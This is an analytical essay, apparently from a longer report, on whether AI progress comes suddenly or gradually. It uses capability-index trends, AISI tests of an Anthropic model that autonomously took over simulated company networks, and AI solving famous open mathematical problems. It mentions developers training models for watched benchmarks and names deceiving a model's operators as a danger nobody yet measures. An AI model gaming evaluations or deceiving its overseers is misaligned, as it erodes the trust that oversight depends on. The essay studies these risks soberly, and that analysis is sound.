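General test scores are among the metrics AI developers compete over most, because every frontier developer wants to have the best model. By contrast, most customers never ask for skill at breaking into computers, and in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at this. If Yudkowsky is right that the quantity that matters for risk may not be the one companies are improving, general scores could stay on trend while a dangerous ability such as hacking jumps suddenly.

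### One scale for many tests

A single test is useful for only a few years. At first no model can do it, and later the best models all score close to 100%, so the test can't separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by using the models' results to link different tests. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help place all three tests on the same scale. Schools use similar mathematics to compare students who sat different exams.

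Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the test's slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It then estimates every model's capability and every test's difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It uses no information about a model's age, maker or size.

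The WeirdML and ARC-AGI tests both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. The last two rows below apply the formula to the two highest scores models had reached by early November 2026.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

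ARC-AGI separates a model scoring 140 on the index from one scoring 150 very well, but it is almost useless for separating 169 from 174. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests.

### A five-point record

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI fits a straight line to each group. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

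The change of slope has mattered more than that step. If the old line had continued, the best model in November 2026 would have scored about 146. The actual record was 174, a score the old line would have taken more than four more years to reach. If both lines stay straight, that gap will grow to ten years in about 2032, even if no single release looks sudden.

Anthropic set that record with Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the current rate of progress, the step is worth

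5 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.36 years, or about four months

Some of that progress was expected from the passage of time alone. GPT-6 Astra is missing from the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September, so it had probably been out for ten weeks at most. Subtracting that time leaves a jump equal to two to four months of progress.

Fable 5.2 looks slightly more impressive when compared with the trend line, which gives 168 for mid-November. That puts the model about five months ahead of trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new record at that date was 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was high but just inside the range. Fable 5.2 no longer leads the index alone. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the two leading models.

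A ten-year jump, the threshold in AI Impacts' survey, would be a gain of about 140 points in one release. That is more than the 120-point gap between the weakest model in Epoch AI's data, a small chatbot from April 2023 that scores 54, and the strongest, Fable 5.2.

A smaller acceleration could still matter. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect rapid gains like those that might follow if AI took over AI research. Bogaart and colleagues think AI could be speeding up progress by contributing to research, but they call Fable's score "just one data point".

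### Where the index can mislead

The scores have no natural unit. Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it could have picked any other two numbers. Measuring a jump in months of past progress partly solves this problem, since the units cancel, but it doesn't show what a model that scores five points higher can do.

One rough way to interpret the scores is to convert them into the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR, a research non-profit, measures by how long the tasks take a skilled person. When the index began, Epoch AI found that five points roughly matched a doubling of task length. At 14 points a year, task length would double about every 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months implied by METR's own software tests. A 140-point jump would be 28 doublings, a factor of about 270 million, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to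 tasks that take a person 30,000 years.

The index could not measure such a jump. A model needs at least four test scores between 10% and 90% to be placed on the index, and a model 140 points ahead would score close to 100% on almost every existing test. Epoch AI could tell that the model was far better than any before it, but not how much better.

Small steps are hard to measure too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, three points below the figure Bogaart and colleagues use. Scores change as new test results come in, and a three-point revision is more than half the size of Fable 5.2's record-setting step. Faulty questions add to the uncertainty. One version of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, had an error rate of 43%, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which describes how the group rescales scores to allow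 for this.

Developers can also train for the tests they know people watch, and they choose which results to publish. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but this doesn't prevent developers from training for the tests. Safety measures, on the other hand, can lower scores. Claude Fable 5, for example, passed some sensitive questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one independent evaluation.

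A single number also leaves out differences between skills. In Lee's figures, Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it was bad at software engineering. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real work from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

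The most serious gap for this debate is the lack of public scores for private models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If a company held back a model 20 points better than its best public one, it would be about 17 months ahead, and that lead would not appear in the public index. The company itself could see the difference. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the organisation, describes an internal version of the index at Anthropic that draws on hundreds of mostly private tests.

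### Eight developers within six months

Epoch AI's data also show how many developers are close to the frontier. The table gives each developer's best model at the end of August 2026. The last column shows how much earlier the first model to score at least as high was released.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.7 | 0 |
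| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, August | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August | 155.2 | 6 |

Three of the eight are Chinese, with delays of four to six months. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* gives a slightly longer American lead of seven months, which it attributes to America having about ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models seem to train harder for well-known tests, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

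No model has stayed on top for long. Thirteen models set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average, and the longest gap between records was 104 days. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model ranked second of 148 when Anthropic released it in November 2025 and has since dropped to 65th of 248.

Companies hold the lead for longer than models do, because they often beat their own scores. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records, and led for three stretches of about six or seven months each. Google led twice, for 16 days and 23 days. Many developers are only a few months behind the frontier, but far fewer are at the very front, so one company could plausibly have an advantage for half a year.

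This is what the competition argument predicts for a contested metric. Many groups are close together, and each new record represents a few months of progress at most. But some of the smoothness comes from the number of releases. When eight companies release models at different times, the best public score rises in small steps even if each company's progress is quite uneven. The smooth public line is therefore good evidence that the world as a whole advances gradually, but weaker evidence that any one company does.

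### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to a limited group of companies to find and fix flaws in important software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16.

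AISI later tested a newer version of the same model on this network and a second, harder one, and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Full takeovers of the first network, in 10 attempts | Full takeovers of the second network, in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 0 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, April | 3 | 0 |
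| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 3 |

Developers have reported similar results for their own models on another set of simulated attacks, by the security company Irregular. Anthropic reported success rates of 16.6% for Opus 4.8 (released in May), 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Mythos 5 (released in June). Google had reported 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, its best model of late 2025.

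These networks were easier to attack than real ones because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into a separate index to measure the size of the advance. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on such tests.

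AISI's own trend allows a rougher check. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, managed tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take eight to twelve hours.

If Mythos Preview's true figure was eight hours, it was 30 times Sonnet 4.5's. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, ordinary progress over the six months between them would have multiplied the figure by about 2.5. The remaining factor of 12 is equivalent to another 17 months of progress at that rate. At the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, a doubling every eight months, the jump would be equivalent to 33 months of additional progress.

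This calculation may overstate the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the best model at hacking at the time. It may also understate the jump, because Mythos Preview had reached the top of the test and nobody knows how much further it could have gone. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. When AISI removed the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a figure. Still, seven months is the best estimate, and even 33 months is far below ten years.

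### Hacking compared with general ability

GPT-5.5 offers the cleanest comparison because it has a score on both indexes. In April it was about one month behind the general trend, and its more expensive Pro version was about one month ahead. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the hacking trend. Its lead on hacking was only two to four months larger than on the general index, but the difference is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect.

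The comparison is less direct for Mythos Preview because Epoch AI's September data include no general score for it. Part of its seven-month lead in hacking may come from being a better model overall. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was within a month of the general trend. The general scores of public models were not unusual that spring, while AISI and Anthropic were seeing a model that could take over a company network unaided.

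The gap between test scores and practical effects may be larger. In the spring test, Mythos Preview's early version completed 22 steps on average where Opus 4.6 had completed 16, an improvement of about 40%. But complete takeovers went from none in ten to three in ten. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, then

- at 95% per step, the whole attack succeeds 19% of the time
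- at 99% per step, it succeeds 72% of the time

These numbers are only an illustration, because the steps of a real attack differ in difficulty. They show how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of completed attacks, which supports Yudkowsky's argument that effects need not grow in proportion to ability. Rivals can do little to prevent this, because it results from the length of the task.

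Emberson (2026) reports in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in their software in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers.

Spending may explain much of that increase. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that AI tools had already checked several times. Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly better than earlier ones at exploiting flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at finding them.

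### By-product or product

Yudkowsky's claim is strongest if hacking ability arrived without anyone aiming for it. Published test scores are some evidence about whether Anthropic trained Mythos for hacking or the skill came with general improvement, but they are not conclusive.

Progress in hacking has closely followed progress in programming. AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks is close to METR's 4.2 months for software tasks, as one would expect if both draw on the same skill. GPT-5.5, which came from a different company 16 days after Mythos Preview, also beat the hacking trend. That would be unlikely if the improvement depended on a special method at Anthropic.

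Mythos Preview seems to have stood out less in programming than in hacking. Adding it to METR's results shortens the doubling time for software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4.0. That change is small, since leaving out a single earlier model can move AISI's estimate for hacking by as much as 0.6 months. Either Mythos had something extra that helped with hacking in particular, or its programming had become reliable enough for long attacks to start working.

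Companies also pay attention to hacking ability. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and they will pay for a model that can find it. OpenAI has a version of GPT-5.5 for security work and a programme called Daybreak that funds the search for flaws. Kan and colleagues include cybersecurity among the eleven fields in which they expect the best models to be most valuable. Developers report hacking scores for their new models and compare them with earlier ones. By 2026, developers were at least partly competing on hacking ability, so the competition argument applies more easily to it than to an ability nobody sells, such as deceiving a model's operators.

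### The reply from coding

Defenders of the competition argument can say that Mythos was predictable from the right metric, coding ability, on which companies have competed fiercely. Hacking depends largely on understanding code, so if coding ability doubles about every four months, hacking ability should too, and it roughly did. This agrees with Christiano's view that everyday AI and powerful AI are the same kind of technology.

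The reply is convincing about the pace of hacking progress but less so about its timing. Anyone relying on the coding trend would have expected strong hacking models in 2026, but probably not in April, because that trend doesn't explain Mythos Preview's extra seven months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in hacking in February. Opus 4.6 was then about two months behind the trend on the general index, so the general score was a poor guide to hacking twice within three months.

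Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who looks for a contested metric after a surprise will usually find one that was rising. Coding is a fairer choice than most, since METR's tests measured it before Mythos existed and its connection with hacking was obvious. Predictors of other dangers are harder to name in advance. Skill at persuasion might follow from writing ability, from knowledge of psychology or from neither, and nobody has shown which commercial test would predict skill at concealment.

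This case therefore partly supports Yudkowsky's claim. The dangerous ability did run ahead of the metric that companies compete on, and a practical threshold made the effects look more sudden than the scores. But the lead was a matter of months, and on AISI's first network GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview within weeks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 has reached the level that closed frontier models had reached six or seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

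Competition kept Anthropic from being the only company with this ability for long, but the ability is no safer when more companies have it. Half a year is also little time to repair the world's software. A government that wanted more notice would have done best to measure hacking ability directly, as AISI did. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Direct measurement works only for dangers that someone has thought to test for, and only on models that the developer lets testers access.

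## Mathematical proofs by AI in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI models' hacking ability was a few months ahead of their general test scores, but their mathematical ability advanced much further. In the summer of 2025, they could solve competition problems written for schoolchildren. By the end of 2026, they had helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is also where Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a prediction they disagreed on.

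### A bet on a gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which some of the world's best high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky gave odds on AI winning a gold medal, and Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The terms required an AI built before the contest to reach the gold standard, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

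Christiano had started at 4%, but he raised his estimate after looking at past papers, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems. He kept 4% as his estimate for the harder task of solving the year's most difficult problem.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. The company said the model worked under the same rules as human contestants, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result the same month. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that several models solved five of the six problems, and that few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly.

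The deadline was still somewhat unclear because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025". On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the stricter reading, which required the AI to exist before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had worked out in advance how much each outcome should shift someone's trust between him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the shift would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, a factor of only 1.1. A commenter thought doubling was far too strong when neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano basically agreed.

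Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is gradual in crowded fields, because automated theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in it, and it had little economic value. His view allows for sudden progress in an area like that. The bet mostly tested how hard Olympiad problems are for machines, which Christiano had overestimated.

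Progress toward gold was also fairly gradual. An AI system had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and Christiano had given a bronze or silver about a 20% chance. Rivals then caught up, as usual. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had won gold at the most recent Olympiad.

### From puzzles to open problems

Olympiad problems have known answers, so the medals did not show that AI could do research. A better early test was the list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which range from curiosities to central questions in number theory. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on the list changed from "open" to "solved" during 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the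 precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the list had 1,179 conjectures in October 2025, and language models then began helping to solve minor ones.

Bigger results followed in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| 23 July | The Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture, 30 years old, is false |
| 30 July | The Maxwell conjecture, 153 years old, is false |
| 1 August | OpenAI publishes ten results from an internal version of its model Astra |
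| September | OpenAI shows that the Navier–Stokes equations for flowing fluids can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid |
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes results on 372 open problems |
| 26 October | OpenAI publishes three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proves the Riemann hypothesis |

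According to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI began to do superhuman mathematics within a single month that included the July and August results. The October release was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems. Of 372 problems, the model fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reckoned in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He noted that the model had failed on over 90% of the problems, and that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the field's most famous question.

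### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, put these results on a longer timeline by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

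The 32 solutions arrived in half a year. At the average rate of the earlier period, which lasted 34 years, they would have taken more than 34 years. On AI Impacts' measure, mathematics was therefore at least 33 years ahead of its trend, well past the ten-year threshold in the group's survey. No step in general test scores or hacking ability was nearly that large.

The size of the jump depends on the baseline, as it did for the *Great Eastern*. If every year had matched the record of four solutions, 32 solutions would equal eight years' output and the jump would be seven and a half years. The average is a fairer baseline, because nobody had kept up the record pace.

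Ranking by mentions also has drawbacks. It favours fame over importance, and it does not measure how hard people were working on a problem when it was solved. If the mentions came mainly from recent papers, the ranking would miss some questions that were settled long ago and are no longer discussed, which would make past progress look slower than it was. But even if the true total for 1992 to 2025 were three times as high, 32 solutions would still equal more than 11 years of solutions at that rate.

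These results came from several models and at least two companies over six months, whereas the jumps in AI Impacts' survey were mostly single advances, such as the first atomic bomb. Anyone following the news would have seen the pace rise between July and October and could have changed plans in the meantime. The gains also did not all go to one developer, since Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis about six weeks after OpenAI's big release.

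The results still came very unevenly, with 372 problems in a single day. Some of that unevenness arose because OpenAI produced results steadily but published them in a burst. Its proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, is dated 23 September, and its faster method for multiplying matrices is dated 2 October.

### Two refutations within days

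3-SAT is a puzzle in which you set on-off switches to satisfy a list of rules, each requiring at least one of three switches to be in a given position. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of switches.

According to Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm for the company's refutation on 16 October, with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI released its own refutation ten days later, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published its paper the next day. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

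The hypothesis had gone unrefuted for 27 years. If two groups had each refuted it at a random time in that period, the chance that they did so within ten days of each other would have been about 0.2%. The chance of such a coincidence on at least one problem was higher, because OpenAI tried thousands of problems and Anthropic may have tried many of the same ones. Even so, both companies must have had models that autumn that were good enough to find a refutation.

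A similar pair of results had appeared in September. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakdown result for the Euler equations, a simpler description of fluids, one day before OpenAI announced its result on Navier–Stokes (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct, so this pair is weaker evidence of independent discovery.

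The two refutations show that competition can do little to smooth some metrics. Several companies had been improving their models in parallel, and two of them reached the level needed to refute the hypothesis at about the same time. Neither would have had the result to itself for long, but the hypothesis still went from open to refuted in one step.

Human experts quickly caught up with the argument. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. This suggests that people could have found a refutation earlier if more had looked. Researchers valued the hypothesis because many other results followed from it, so they had reason to build on it rather than attack it. The refutation was probably close to what Peter Thiel calls a secret, an important truth that is undiscovered but within reach.

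The practical effect was much smaller than the theoretical one. With *n* switches, the old hypothesis implied a running time of at least 2^(*cn*), where *c* is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

2^(*n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

with an unknown constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the algorithm saves nothing over trying every setting when there are 65,536 switches. At 2^64 switches, it cuts the exponent by only a quarter. No computer could finish either calculation. A famous question can therefore fall overnight without anybody being able to do anything new the next day.

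### Why the count rose so suddenly

Open problems are an unusual measure of ability because people have already solved the ones they could. An AI that improves steadily from the level of a schoolchild to that of a professor solves almost none of them along the way. It starts to solve many once it can do things that the people who tried before it could not.

The formula behind Epoch AI's general index gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried have an average difficulty of 185 on that index and a slope of 0.2, values chosen here to match the model's success rate. A model scoring 150 would solve about 4 of them, one scoring 162 about 40, and one scoring 174 about 400. Over this range, steady progress on the metric that companies compete on, at the recent pace of 14 points a year, would multiply the number of solved problems by ten about every ten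 months.

That is very fast, but OpenAI went from ten published results to 372 in about two months. Part of the difference must come from how many problems it tried. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed in August that OpenAI had solved at most 1 to 5% of the conjectures it attempted. At those rates, ten successes would mean between 200 and 1,000 attempts, compared with 4,000 by October. But the August results were only a selection, so OpenAI may already have solved more than ten.

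Trying more problems cost very little. OpenAI said that the tokens needed to find its ten August results would have cost about $2,000 in total (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Leech and colleagues put the October results very roughly at $100 to $1,000 each. If failures cost no more than successes, attempting all 4,000 problems cost at most $4 million. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars every quarter, so one of them could increase its spending on mathematics a hundredfold with little effect on its budget.

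AI mathematics was a neglected field by the same spending test that put the Wright Flyer and AlphaGo in neglected fields, since any large company could easily have spent ten times as much on it. A defender of the competition argument could therefore say that this jump does not count against the argument. That defence is fair but not very reassuring, because most of the effort behind these results went into the general models, on which companies had spent enormous sums in fierce competition. General capability rose smoothly, and the jump came when somebody applied it to a field with a century of unsolved problems and very little AI spending. The same could happen in any field where people have not yet tried the latest models.

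There had also been warnings that few people took seriously. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that when AI solved its first Erdős problems, people thought that perhaps nobody had tried those problems, or that a similar solution was already in the literature. Those doubts were reasonable, but the successes were still a sign of where the models were heading. A mathematician who followed the Erdős list from October 2025 had nearly a year's notice of the big October release.

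The notice was vague, however. By August 2026 AI had solved only 3 of the 50 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. That month, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematics had probably sped up but that the change was hard to measure. It suggested counting solutions to problems on existing lists, such as the Millennium Prize problems. This is a good way to avoid choosing problems in hindsight, but most problems on such lists are very hard, so the count stays near zero until shortly before it rises sharply.

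Of the three explanations, the threshold seems the most important. Extra attempts would have achieved little with the models of 2024, and the early successes came from the same rise in ability that later produced the wave. But the threshold was specific to proving or disproving statements that somebody else had already written down. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the October release a watershed but says it brought little progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast effort to connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. He adds that even solving all of those problems would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

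### Whether AI research will follow

Patel thinks AI will soon advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel starts from an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who says there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thinks these abilities matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a solved conjecture is valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new training recipe produces a better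 model, and they will use one even if nobody can explain why it works.

He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had identified the benefits of attention, the technique at its centre, before 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel thinks current models are especially good at this kind of discovery, which takes great persistence and an ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields.

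Patel concedes that AI has done best at the parts of mathematics that are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, but the counts do not support that example. Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of the solutions people had found over the past decade. These counts help Patel's case, since a model that can prove general statements has a broader skill than one that mostly searches for counterexamples.

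One reason to expect a longer wait than Patel does is that ideas for training AI can cost far more to check than formal proofs. A computer can verify a formal proof cheaply, and a model that fails on nine problems out of ten wastes a few hundred dollars on each failure. An idea for training AI has to be tested by experiment. Suppose a model proposes 4,000 such ideas and a tenth of them work. If each test costs $10,000, testing them all costs $40 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. If each test requires a $10 million training run, the total is $40 billion. Small experiments would have missed much of the transformer's value, because its advantage grew with the size of the model. Whether AI research follows mathematics therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small models.

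Mathematics also had an enormous stock of precisely stated, unanswered questions. Once models have solved the ones within their reach, the pace should fall until better models arrive. AI research may have fewer well-defined questions, but answering them produces better models. A new theorem can help with later proofs, but it does not improve the model used to find them. The comparison with mathematics could therefore make a sudden jump in general capability seem either more or less likely than it is.

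Patel reports that METR spent three months at Anthropic and found that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

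METR's figure happens to match the start of the self-improvement loop that Christiano sketched, in which research speed doubles in a year and then again in six months. On that schedule, Anthropic would reach four times its 2025 pace by about May 2027. If the second doubling takes at least as long as the first, Patel's forecast will look too early.
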